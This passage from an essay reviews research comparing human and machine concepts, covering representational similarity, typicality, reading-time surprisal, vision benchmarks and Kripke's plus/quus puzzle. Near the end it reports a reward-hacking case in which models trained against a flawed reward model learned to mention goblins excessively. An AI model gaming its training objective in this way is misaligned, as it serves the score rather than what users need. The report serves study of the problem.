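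*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width, the length of a model's list of numbers. Extra dimensions raise CKA by chance, as in the example of the five equidistant items, and some models in this test had eight times as many dimensions as there were pictures. The other cause is depth. Each layer of a network produces a new representation, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 32-layer networks gives 1,024 chances of a high score, and comparing two 64-layer networks gives 4,096.

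Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, which destroys any real correspondence with the pictures. They then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers, and did this many times to see which scores arise by chance. The threshold $\tau$ is a score that only about 5 percent of shuffles exceed. It becomes the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

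For example, a raw score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 12 language models and 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure that uses all the distances, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, since the chance level for ten neighbours among 1,024 items is about 1 percent at any width. The models did not agree on how far away those neighbours were. Gröger's group therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that capable models converge on which items are near which.

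### Structure without distances

Nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways, because it looks only at an item's closest neighbours and it ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) investigates which of these differences explains the result. It uses a measure that covers all the items at once but still ignores distances. This measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every item with the least total length. In the example, both models' trees link the robin to the sparrow, the sparrow to the penguin, and the drone to the kite. Model A's tree joins the birds to the other two items through the penguin, while Model B's does so through the robin. The trees therefore share three of their four links.

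On the same 204 pairs, both the neighbours and the trees agreed more than chance would explain in every pair. Pairs that scored high on one measure also scored high on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then brought distances back in. They gave each shared link a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and $\tau$ (no longer a threshold) sets how strict the comparison is. With $\tau = 1$, a link that is twice as long in one model counts half. With $\tau = 0.1$ it counts about a thousandth.

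At $\tau = 1$, the neighbour score kept 86 percent of its unweighted value and the tree score 83 percent. At $\tau = 0.1$ they kept 39 and 35 percent, and at $\tau = 0.01$ about 6 percent each. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, but larger models also lost much of their lead over smaller ones, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

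The evidence for the global half of that conclusion is thin. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. All three shared links in the example are of this kind. In the models they studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links that trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats the neighbour result. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance in almost every pair of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number grows with model size.

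### Does the calibration remove the trend?

Shi and colleagues also question the calibration that removed most of the CKA trend. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, and the threshold for a best match across layers depends on the layers with the highest chance level. If the chance level rises faster than the score as models grow, calibration can turn an increase in measured similarity into a decrease. The model with a raw score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40 ended up at 0.25 after calibration. A smaller model with a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30 ends up at 0.29, so the larger model looks less similar.

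They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over vision models, in four families of language models:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held for Pythia because its raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction in all four model families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

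This is a good reason to doubt that calibration has refuted the Platonic hypothesis, but it does not establish the hypothesis. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. All the trends also look fragile, because a processing choice that has nothing to do with concepts can reverse even the result that survived calibration. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling the representations to equal length. When Shi and colleagues scaled without clipping, at a middle layer of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

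The amount of agreement is also small. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses when researchers use many more pictures but still count the same number of neighbours. Shi and colleagues saw the same with everyday photographs. A typical vision model and language model shared 9.1 percent of their ten nearest neighbours with 256 pictures, but only 0.85 percent with 16,384. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to scale. Among 16,384 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a robin may all be of small brown birds, so the models have to agree on much finer distinctions. Chance overlap fell by an even larger factor, from 3.9 to 0.06 percent, so the two kinds of model do share something at the finer scale, but they disagree about nearly all of the closest neighbours.

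### What a difference in distance means

A difference in distances need not be a difference in concepts. Suppose a network computes its output by applying weights $W$ to a representation $h$. If we stretch the representation by an invertible matrix $V$ and change the weights to compensate, the output stays the same:

$$W h = (W V^{-1})(V h)$$

Two networks can behave identically on every input and still have a low CKA, a measure of how similar their representations are. Shi and colleagues produced such differences with very simple networks that learn to reconstruct their input. Under plain training, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances or neighbours at any dataset size. When the researchers added a standard penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably on datasets of about 4,000 examples or more.

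The training objective can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues studied pairs of learners trained on the same kind of data with different objectives, using a small mathematical model whose best solution can be computed exactly. With $2^{34}$ examples, 94 of 96 pairs agreed on the complete order of distances among eight test items. They never agreed on the distances themselves, and more data would not help, because each objective distorts the distances differently. Real vision and language models must also differ in other ways, since allowing for this kind of distortion explained almost none of their remaining disagreement about distances.

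In both cases, systems with the same amount of computation ended up with different representations. A low similarity score is therefore poor evidence that different computational limits have led to different concepts. A high score is also limited as evidence of shared meaning, because it doesn't show what a representation applies to. A state that responds to robins might stand for robins alone, or for robins and small drones. Philosophers call this ambiguity the disjunction problem.

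### Models that learned from people

Models could agree perfectly with each other and still disagree with people. Two image classifiers, for example, could agree on every photograph and both mistake the altered apple for a toaster. The models in these tests also learned from text that people wrote and photographs that people took, so their agreement may reflect that shared source rather than a structure that any learner would find.

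Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that independently trained systems share a good deal of structure. In one experiment they review, Schnaus and colleagues used this structure to match image classes to words. They had no examples of pictures paired with their names, and used only the relations among the images and the relations among the words. Their method labelled 51.1 percent of the pictures correctly on a standard set of ten classes, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Quine's linguist had more evidence than this, since she heard "gavagai" while a rabbit was in view.

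Ramidi and Scharp reject the conclusion that the models have discovered a fundamental level of reality. They suggest that the shared structure might come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. The last two would affect every dataset we have, so adding more models of the usual kind could not rule them out. Whether the structure is fundamental matters less for communication between people and machines. A model that has picked up specifically human ways of dividing the world is easier for us to talk to, even if an alien would divide it differently. Only comparisons with people can show whether models have picked up these human divisions.

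### Categories and typical members

People judge both what belongs to a category and how typical each member is. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models on both kinds of judgment, using data from psychology experiments that Eleanor Rosch published in 1973 and 1975 and Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg published in 1978. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and clothing, with people's ratings of how typical each item is. The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The study required access to the models' representations, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

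To test category boundaries, the researchers ran a clustering program on each model's representations, set to form as many groups as people had. They scored the groups against the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the representations at the input layer, which encode words without context, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

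The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, for instance "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with people's typicality ratings. BERT's rank correlation at the input layer was 0.38, but for most models of the kind behind current chatbots it was below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best generally matched people's typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

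Model size did not predict either result well. If human and machine concepts differed mainly because of differences in computation, one might expect a clearer difference between the smallest model and the largest, which is 200 times its size. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because BERT also differs from the larger models in design. It learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while they predict the next word.

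Shani and colleagues' most striking claim is that models compress more efficiently than people and lose meaning as a result. They score a set of categories $C$ for items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{e_i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c\rVert^2$$

where a lower score is better. The first term is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is, so it is small when there are few, broad categories. The second is the average squared distance between an item's representation $e_i$ and the centre of its category, $\bar{e}_c$. It is small when the members of each category lie close together. The weight $\beta$ was 1. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

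The method almost guarantees this result. The second term measures distances in the model's own space, and the clustering program searches for groups that make those distances small. The people in Rosch's experiments didn't have that space to work with. In Model B from the example, the human categories (three birds in one group, the drone and the kite in the other) score about 125, while putting the penguin in one group and everything else in the other scores about 21. "Bird" looks wasteful only because Model B places the penguin so far from the other birds. The score therefore shows that human categories don't fit a model's space perfectly, which the boundary test had already shown. It doesn't independently measure how people trade compression against meaning.

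The typicality result is better evidence of a real difference, but it rests on the distance between "robin" and "bird" at one layer, which reflects only part of what a model has learned about robins. A model might store what it needs to judge typicality in another form and still give human-like answers when asked directly.

### The odd one out

Another method compares choices. A person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object sets the context for comparing the other two. A tomato and milk go together as food when the third object is a table, but if it is wine, milk and wine may go together as drinks. The test also reveals the disagreement that comparing nearest neighbours missed in the earlier example. Given a robin, a penguin and a drone, Model A would pick the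 drone as the odd one out and Model B would pick the penguin.

The main collection of human answers, THINGS, covers 1,854 objects. It now holds 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). That is under half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets, so researchers fit a representation to the answers they have and use it to predict the rest.

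In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du and colleagues put the same kind of question to ChatGPT-3.5, which handled only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also took images. As Ramidi and Scharp describe it, Du and colleagues fitted a 66-dimensional representation to each model's answers and to the human participants' answers. Many of the models' dimensions had an obvious interpretation, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern", and the models' representations aligned strongly with the human one. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese state news agency, reported that models that take images as well as text matched people's choices more consistently.

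Both models are now several generations old. A random triplet is also an easy test of shared concepts. One triplet in the collection is an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and anyone who can tell animals from tools will probably reject the abacus. Few random triplets consist of three birds or three chairs, where the answer would depend on finer distinctions. The strong agreement therefore fits Shani and colleagues' finding that models get broad categories right, but it is weaker evidence about distinctions within those categories.

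A model may also answer one kind of question much as people do without having a single, stable set of concepts behind all its answers. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested people and GPT-3 with triplets, pairwise ratings and lists of features. On the triplets, the similarities derived from GPT-3's answers accounted for 80 percent of the variance in those derived from people's. But GPT-3's answers were less consistent across the three methods than people's were. Its similarities from one method accounted for less than half the variance in those from the others. Later models may be more consistent.

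### How far people agree

People do not always agree on these triplets either. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses the agreement between participants to estimate that even an ideal model of human similarity would predict only about 68 percent of individual choices, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The language models in that study scored below this ceiling. A model with 60 percent accuracy would be only about 8 percentage points below it.

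Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked whether such disagreement is noise or whether people have different concepts. The estimate of 10 to 30 variants of common nouns comes from this study. They assigned each of 1,799 people one target, which was an animal for half of them and an American politician for the other half. Someone assigned "finch" was asked, for example, whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch, and answered 36 such questions twice.

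People gave the same answer the second time in 88 percent of cases, so they were not guessing. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged only 50 percent and ranged from 33 to 62 percent across concepts. With two possible answers, two people from the same group agree at least about half the time on average, however divided the group is, so the 33 percent figure must come from a stricter measure. The 50 percent average therefore can't literally mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree, which is how Marti and colleagues interpret it.

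In their other, more informative analysis, they sorted people into clusters with similar patterns of answers, allowing for the 12 percent of answers that people changed so that inconsistency alone would not create clusters. These clusters are the variants in the estimate. Politicians had more of them (9 to 19 each) than animals did (5 to 13 each). Two random people had a 14 to 70 percent chance of being in the same cluster for animals, and a 13 to 33 percent chance for politicians. Participants expected about two thirds of others to share their answer, even when almost nobody did.

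In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about the animals' and politicians' features. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. Two people who disagree about that will rarely misunderstand each other about which animals are seals. People can differ in what they associate with a concept, or find similar to it, and still apply the word to the same things. Most of the variation that Marti and colleagues found may be of this kind.

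This makes the gap between models and people harder to interpret. Shani and colleagues compared models with average ratings, and the odd-one-out studies pool the answers of thousands of people. The average may not match any one person, so someone with stable but unusual concepts could also score poorly on these tests. A better comparison would use Marti and colleagues' method and treat a model as one more participant. If its answers fell into one of the human clusters, it would differ from most people only in the way that people differ from one another. A cluster that contained many models and no people would be much stronger evidence of a machine concept.

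## Do human limits make a machine read and see more as people do?

To isolate the effect of a limit, researchers can train two models on the same text, in the same order and from the same starting weights, restricting the memory of only one, and then compare both with people. Comparisons between finished models can't isolate this effect because the models differ in many other ways. If human concepts result largely from the limits that Griffiths describes, the restricted model should end up closer to people. This experiment is the most direct test of whether different limits lead to different ways of compressing the same input.

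Researchers have mostly compared models with people on how long each word takes to read and, in vision, on how neurons respond to pictures. Neither measures concepts directly.

### Surprisal and reading time

People read predictable words faster. The usual measure of how unpredictable a word is, its surprisal, comes from the probability that a language model gives to the word $w_t$ after the words before it:

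$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A word's surprisal is the number of bits needed to record it using a model's predictions, as in the two-part codes behind epiplexity. If the model gives "banana" a probability of 1 in 256 after "I purchased a", the surprisal of "banana" is 8 bits. If it gives "cassowary" a probability of about one in a million, the surprisal is about 20 bits, and a person should take longer to read the word.

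Reading times come from two kinds of experiment. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and in eye-tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on it. To measure a model's fit, researchers predict the times from simple facts such as a word's length and frequency, then add surprisal and see how much the prediction improves:

$$\Delta = \sum_{w} \left[\log p_{\text{with}}(t_w) - \log p_{\text{without}}(t_w)\right]$$

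Here $t_w$ is the observed reading time for word $w$, and the two probabilities come from the predictions with and without surprisal. If adding surprisal made each of 10,000 reading times 1 percent more probable, $\Delta$ would be about 100.

### Models that predict too well

For years, language models that predicted text better also fitted human reading times better. Then *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Within each family, the fit got worse with every increase in size. The larger models underestimated how hard nouns, adjectives and especially names are to read. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of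 training, and that the fit got worse with further training.

Oh and Linzen (2025) suggest in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that memory may explain this reversal. A large model predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers never learned this fact or have forgotten it. Models also keep an exact record of the preceding text. When a passage repeats, they predict the second copy almost perfectly, while people's reading speeds up much less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word.

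On this account, a model with a worse memory should read more as people do. Oh and Linzen describe the existing evidence as observational and preliminary, and some experiments that change a model's memory have contradicted them.

### Fleeting memory

Thamma and Heilbron (2025) came close to the ideal experiment in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*. They trained small transformers of about 14 million parameters, first on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, and later on 100 million. For each model with fading memory, they trained another with perfect memory, starting from the same weights and using the same text in the same order.

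A transformer builds its representation of each word by taking a weighted average over the earlier words. Thamma and Heilbron multiplied the weight of a token $d$ places back by

$$B(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < E \\ 1 - \left(\dfrac{d-E+1}{n-E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)} & \text{if } E \le d < n \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the length of the context window, $\alpha$ sets how steeply memory fades, $e$ is Euler's number, and $E$ is a short buffer with perfect memory. With $\alpha = 2$, a buffer of 10 tokens and a window of, say, 256, a token 10 places back keeps 64 percent of its weight and one 100 places back keeps 17 percent.

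Thamma and Heilbron added the buffer for two reasons. Without it, the models got worse at predicting text and made many spelling errors, because a word can span several tokens and the models were losing its beginning. People also retain the last moment of what they hear almost perfectly. The table gives the average change that fading memory caused with the buffer in place.

| Measure | 10 million words | 100 million words |
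|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (lower is better) | −0.0135 | −0.0207 |
| Correct choices on a grammar test | +1.0 percentage point | +2.3 percentage points |
| Fit to self-paced reading times ($\Delta$) | −176 | −98 |
| Fit to eye-tracking times ($\Delta$) | −17 | −18 |

The forgetful models learned the language slightly better but were worse at predicting human readers. The gain in language prediction was only about as large as the usual difference between two training runs, and it was detectable because each model had a matched counterpart. The grammar gains were mostly in relations between nearby words, such as subject-verb agreement.

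The two usual explanations for a poor fit, too much training data and memorising rare words too well, don't account for this. The models had seen no more text than a child. The fit did worsen mainly on rare words, but if the forgetful models had memorised those words too well, they should have predicted reading times that were too short. Thamma and Heilbron found no such bias.

The experiment supports one step of the argument about limits, because changing the model's memory changed what it learned from the same data. But the change didn't make the model more like a human reader, which the comparison with people was meant to test.

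Two earlier studies found the opposite effect on reading times. Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli made an existing model fit reading times better by giving recent words more weight, but they chose the strength of this weighting to match those times. Christian Clark and colleagues trained models with a different weighting towards recent words and also got a better fit. Thamma and Heilbron object that this weighting varies across parts of the network and spans much more text than human working memory does.

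### What comes between two words

All these limits weaken a word's influence with distance, which may be the wrong way to imitate human forgetting. Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, measured how long 475 people took to read a verb when different material separated it from its subject. In one set of sentences the subject is "the violinist" and the verb is "leaves".

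| Between subject and verb | Words between | Average time on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 490 ms |
| "in the large orchestra" | 4 | 512 ms |
| "that followed the conductor" | 4 | 539 ms |
| "that the conductor followed" | 4 | 583 ms |
| Two nested clauses of the "that followed" kind | 9 | 504 ms |
| Two nested clauses of the "that the conductor followed" kind | 9 | 553 ms |

When four words separated a verb from its subject, the delay ranged from 22 to 93 milliseconds depending on what those words were. Readers were also faster with nine words in between than with four of the same kind, perhaps because some of them gave up on connecting the verb to its subject. A rule that only counts words would not account for most of this pattern.

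Nusbaumer and colleagues found that language models of several designs and sizes all underestimated how much difficulty human readers have. These included n-gram models, which use counts of short word sequences to predict a word from only the few words before it. N-gram models have by far the most severe memory limit of the models tested, so limited access to earlier words isn't enough to reproduce human difficulty.

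Some newer designs make forgetting depend on the words in between. In stick-breaking attention, the weight that word $i$ gives to an earlier word $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = g_{ij} \prod_{j<k<i} (1 - g_{ik})$$

where $g_{ij}$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well word $j$ matches what word $i$ is looking for. Suppose "leaves" is looking for its subject and "violinist" matches at 0.8. With two words in between that match at 0.05 each, "violinist" keeps a weight of 0.72. If those two words match at 0.5 each, as other nouns might, its weight falls to 0.2 at the same distance.

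Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared this design, and another that depends on the intervening words, with three alternatives: a steady penalty for distance, a hard cutoff after two, three or five tokens, and an ordinary transformer without limits. They trained each in two sizes on 10 million, 100 million and 2 billion tokens of text, and compared the models' surprisal with six reading-time datasets.

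A design that depended on the intervening words fitted best in five of the six settings, but this is weak evidence. No limited model fitted significantly better than the ordinary transformer in any setting, and the models with a hard cutoff fitted significantly worse in all six. Leaving out the cutoff models, which never came close to fitting best, two of the four remaining designs depend on the intervening words. If all four were equally good, one of those two would fit best in at least five of six independent settings about 11 percent of the time. These settings were not independent, since they shared the same reading data.

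How well a model predicted text was a much better guide to its fit to reading times. Across all the models, prediction error and fit had a correlation of −0.92. Better prediction still went with a better fit, so these small models had not reached the point where better prediction makes the fit worse. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a worse memory would help a much larger model past that point, which is the case that concerns Oh and Linzen.

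### Counting word pairs

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes a simpler account, in which reading times in ordinary text depend mainly on how common a word is and how often it follows the one or two words before it. A model would then fit reading times best when its predictions are close to those counts.

Surprisal calculated from counts alone, using collections of up to trillions of tokens, correlated most strongly with reading times when it was based on single words and pairs. The correlation fell with each longer sequence. A second analysis covered three families of transformers at many points during training. Early in training, a transformer's predictions resemble single-word frequencies, then counts of pairs, then counts of triples, before depending on more of the context. The more a model's predictions resembled pair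 counts, the better they matched the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it. These two measures had a correlation of 0.967 to 0.993 in every model family and both sets of eye-tracking data.

The speed of reading makes this plausible. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, and the brain needs more than 100 milliseconds to prepare the eye movement. Michaelov and Levy calculate that a reader starts preparing to leave a word at most 450 milliseconds after first looking at the word before it. At that point the brain is still activating the earlier word's meaning, so the decision to move on can't depend much on a full understanding of the sentence.

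Models close to pair counts fit best here, even though Bu and colleagues' hard cutoffs made the fit worse. One reason is that the two studies measured fit differently. Bu and colleagues accounted for a word's length and frequency before adding surprisal, while Michaelov and Levy correlated surprisal with reading times directly. Common words tend to be short and quick to read, so a model close to word counts has an advantage on the direct measure. Michaelov and Levy's transformers also had no special memory limit, and resembled pair counts because they were early in training.

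That leaves the amount of training data as the limit with the clearest effect, but the best fit comes at two billion tokens, several times the high estimate of 400 million words that a person encounters by age 20. Thamma and Heilbron's models also fitted reading times better after 100 million words than after 10 million. If matching human limits were enough to match human readers, the best fit should come with much less data.

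Similar restrictions on machines have so far improved the fit to human reading in some studies, worsened it in others and made no reliable difference in the broadest comparison. This counts against any simple rule that a more limited machine will be more like a person. Perhaps nobody has yet imposed the right limit, since human memory holds on to some words and drops others, grows during childhood and works alongside other limits. But anyone who argues this needs to specify which limit matters before the experiment.

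The choice of measure also affects which model looks more human. Michaelov and Levy point out that more powerful models do better on other measures of language processing, such as the N400, an electrical brain response 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person encounters a word. A larger model can therefore be worse than a smaller one at predicting people's reading times but better at predicting their N400 responses.

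### Better vision models, worse models of vision

The same reversal has appeared in vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares image classifiers with monkeys and people on three benchmarks. As classifiers became more accurate, their agreement with primates first rose, then levelled off or fell.

Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, tests how well the activity inside a classifier predicts the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Among the best-matching classifiers, predictions improved as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rose to about 70 percent. At that level, the classifiers' activity predicted about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and the activity of more accurate classifiers predicted less.

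Linsley and colleagues found a similar turning point when they used recordings that show which parts of a picture make a neuron respond. They tested hundreds of classifiers, of which 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

The third benchmark compares the parts of a picture that people and classifiers use to recognise an object. In an online game called ClickMe, people mark the parts they consider important. Researchers can calculate a similar map for a classifier by measuring how much each pixel affects its decision. The best-matching classifier's map accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps, and agreement dropped sharply in more accurate classifiers. Some of these relied on backgrounds and even watermarks.

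Newer classifiers differ from older ones in data, design and size, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of a limit as Thamma and Heilbron's twins do. Linsley and colleagues looked for features that explained how well classifiers agreed with neurons. Among the less accurate classifiers, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with better agreement. Among the more accurate ones, no feature they examined, including the number of parameters and the variety of training data, explained the differences in agreement.

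They brought classifiers closer to people with a method they call harmonization, in which a classifier learns to label pictures while keeping its own importance map close to the human one. This improved its match with the monkeys' neurons and made its response to deliberately altered images more human-like. Harmonization trains the classifier on what people look at without restricting its memory or computation, so the result suggests that a machine can come closer to human vision without sharing human limits.

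### Classifiers modelled on eye movements

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, based their method on a limit of the eye. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, and their eyes are always moving, so they see an object at many levels of blur. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that this makes human vision harder to fool. They gave a classifier four copies of each picture, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, each with random noise and small shifts, and trained it to label all four at once. They also combined predictions from several layers of the network so that no single layer dominated the result.

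Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their classifiers on pictures in which an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They reported that the classifiers gave the right label for about 72 percent of these pictures in CIFAR-10, a set with ten categories, and 48 percent in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. When they searched for changes that would make a classifier label a picture as a different object, the changes often looked to people like that object. They proposed that a classifier with this property will usually also be hard to fool. The earlier claim that multi-resolution models make more understandable mistakes is based on these classifiers.

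Later tests overturned most of the claim about robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifiers with the published code. Under the original attacks, the classifiers correctly classified 62 percent of images on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100. Stronger attacks reduced these figures to 11 and 14 percent.

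The original attacks had failed because they follow the slope of the classifier's score to find harmful changes, and the random noise and the method of combining layers made that slope misleading. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many random runs and searched on a version that combined layers by a plain average. The altered pictures they found also fooled the original classifier. (An earlier version of their own report had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large. Fort found it, and these figures come from the corrected version.)

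Zhang and colleagues agree that the method has other uses, such as producing images that people can interpret. Some of the changes that fooled the classifier made sense to people, such as those that made a cat look more like a dog, but others did not. So understandable mistakes don't guarantee that a classifier is hard to fool, and they are weak evidence that it recognises objects as people do. The classifier also only partly shared the eye's limit, because one of its four copies of the image was at full resolution, while people never see a whole scene sharply at once.

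### Processing and content

Even a close match on these measures would not establish a shared concept. Reading times measure how much effort a word takes, and two readers can differ in effort but agree on meaning. Oh and Linzen give the example "The old man the boat". Most people take "man" as a noun, get stuck, and go back before they realise that old people are crewing the boat. Language models predict only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can keep several readings open at once. If a model and a person both reach the right reading, they have understood the same thing despite processing the sentence differently.

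People with different concepts can also read at the same speed. Someone who believes that bats are birds may read "bat" just as quickly as a zoologist does. If Michaelov and Levy are right, a table of word pairs can predict much of how long people look at words, although it has no concept of what the words mean. A model could match human reading times in the same way, without sharing human concepts.

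Comparisons with neurons have a similar weakness. For Brain-Score, researchers find the weighted sum of a classifier's internal activity that best predicts each neuron's response. As with the Othello network, a correlation alone doesn't show that the classifier uses the information in its internal activity, or that it counts the same things as birds that people do.

ClickMe comes closest to content because it compares the features on which people and classifiers base their decisions. A classifier that recognises a kind of object by a watermark common in photographs of it may agree with people on every test picture. But it will apply the label differently from people when the watermark is missing or appears on a picture of something else, and only a test that includes such pictures would reveal this.

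## Do humans and machines mean the same thing by error and success?

A classifier that recognises birds by a watermark will label a lorry as a bird if the picture has that watermark. This is an error only by some standard for what the label should apply to. The standard may come from the training objective (the score that training raises), the designer's intention or the user's purpose.

Success by the training objective usually matches what users want, but not always. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a harmless case at OpenAI. A reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models in training learned to mention them, their answers were used to train newer models, and several models ended up mentioning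 creatures excessively. Each mention counted as a success under the training objective, but it didn't help a user who wanted something unrelated, such as a pasta recipe.

Designers and users can also disagree about what counts as an error. The engineers who built a bird detector for an airport would call it a mistake to label a bat "bird". The runway manager, who wants nothing to fly into the engines, may be glad of the alarm.

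A person who calls a bat a bird is also wrong by her own standard, because she is trying to use the word as other people do. She will therefore normally accept a correction. It's harder to say what standard of its own a machine could fail to meet.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke showed that this is hard to say even for people. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a function called quus:

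$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Plus and quus give the same result for all 3,249 pairs of numbers from 0 to 56, so none of your past answers can refute the sceptic. Saying that you learned a general method, such as putting two heaps together and counting them, doesn't refute the sceptic either. You have only ever counted small heaps, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" you meant something that gives 5 when either heap has 57 or more things in it.

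Kripke also argues that having always been disposed to answer 125 doesn't settle what you meant, because people are disposed to make mistakes too. Someone who regularly forgets to carry the one is adding badly, and doesn't mean some other function that she computes perfectly. We can predict from a disposition what a person will answer, but the sceptic asked what she ought to answer. Appealing to simplicity doesn't help either, even though plus takes a shorter program to state than quus. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one hypothesis about a fact over another, and the sceptic denies that there is any such fact here.

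Suppose an engineer trains a network on the 3,249 sums, and it answers 5 to 68 + 57. She can inspect every weight and predict every answer, but she still can't determine from this whether the network has failed at plus or succeeded at quus. She can't determine it from the training objective either, because both functions fit the training data perfectly. Kripke concludes that a machine's output counts as a malfunction because of what its designer intended, but the sceptic can then ask what made the designer mean plus.

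Kripke's answer, which he finds in Wittgenstein, is that nothing about a person considered alone settles what she means. We say that she means plus because her answers agree with other people's and they can correct her when hers differ. Many philosophers reject this answer, but *Asymmetric Communication* makes a similar claim about language models, holding that only people decide whether an output is correct. On that view, a machine has no standard of error apart from the one its users apply.

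The puzzle is equally hard for people and machines, so it gives us no special reason to think that machines have different standards. It does show that agreement on tested cases guarantees little about the next case. This rarely matters between people, since nearly all children who learn small sums go on to do large ones in the same way, but we have to check whether a network does.

### Horses and cows at dusk

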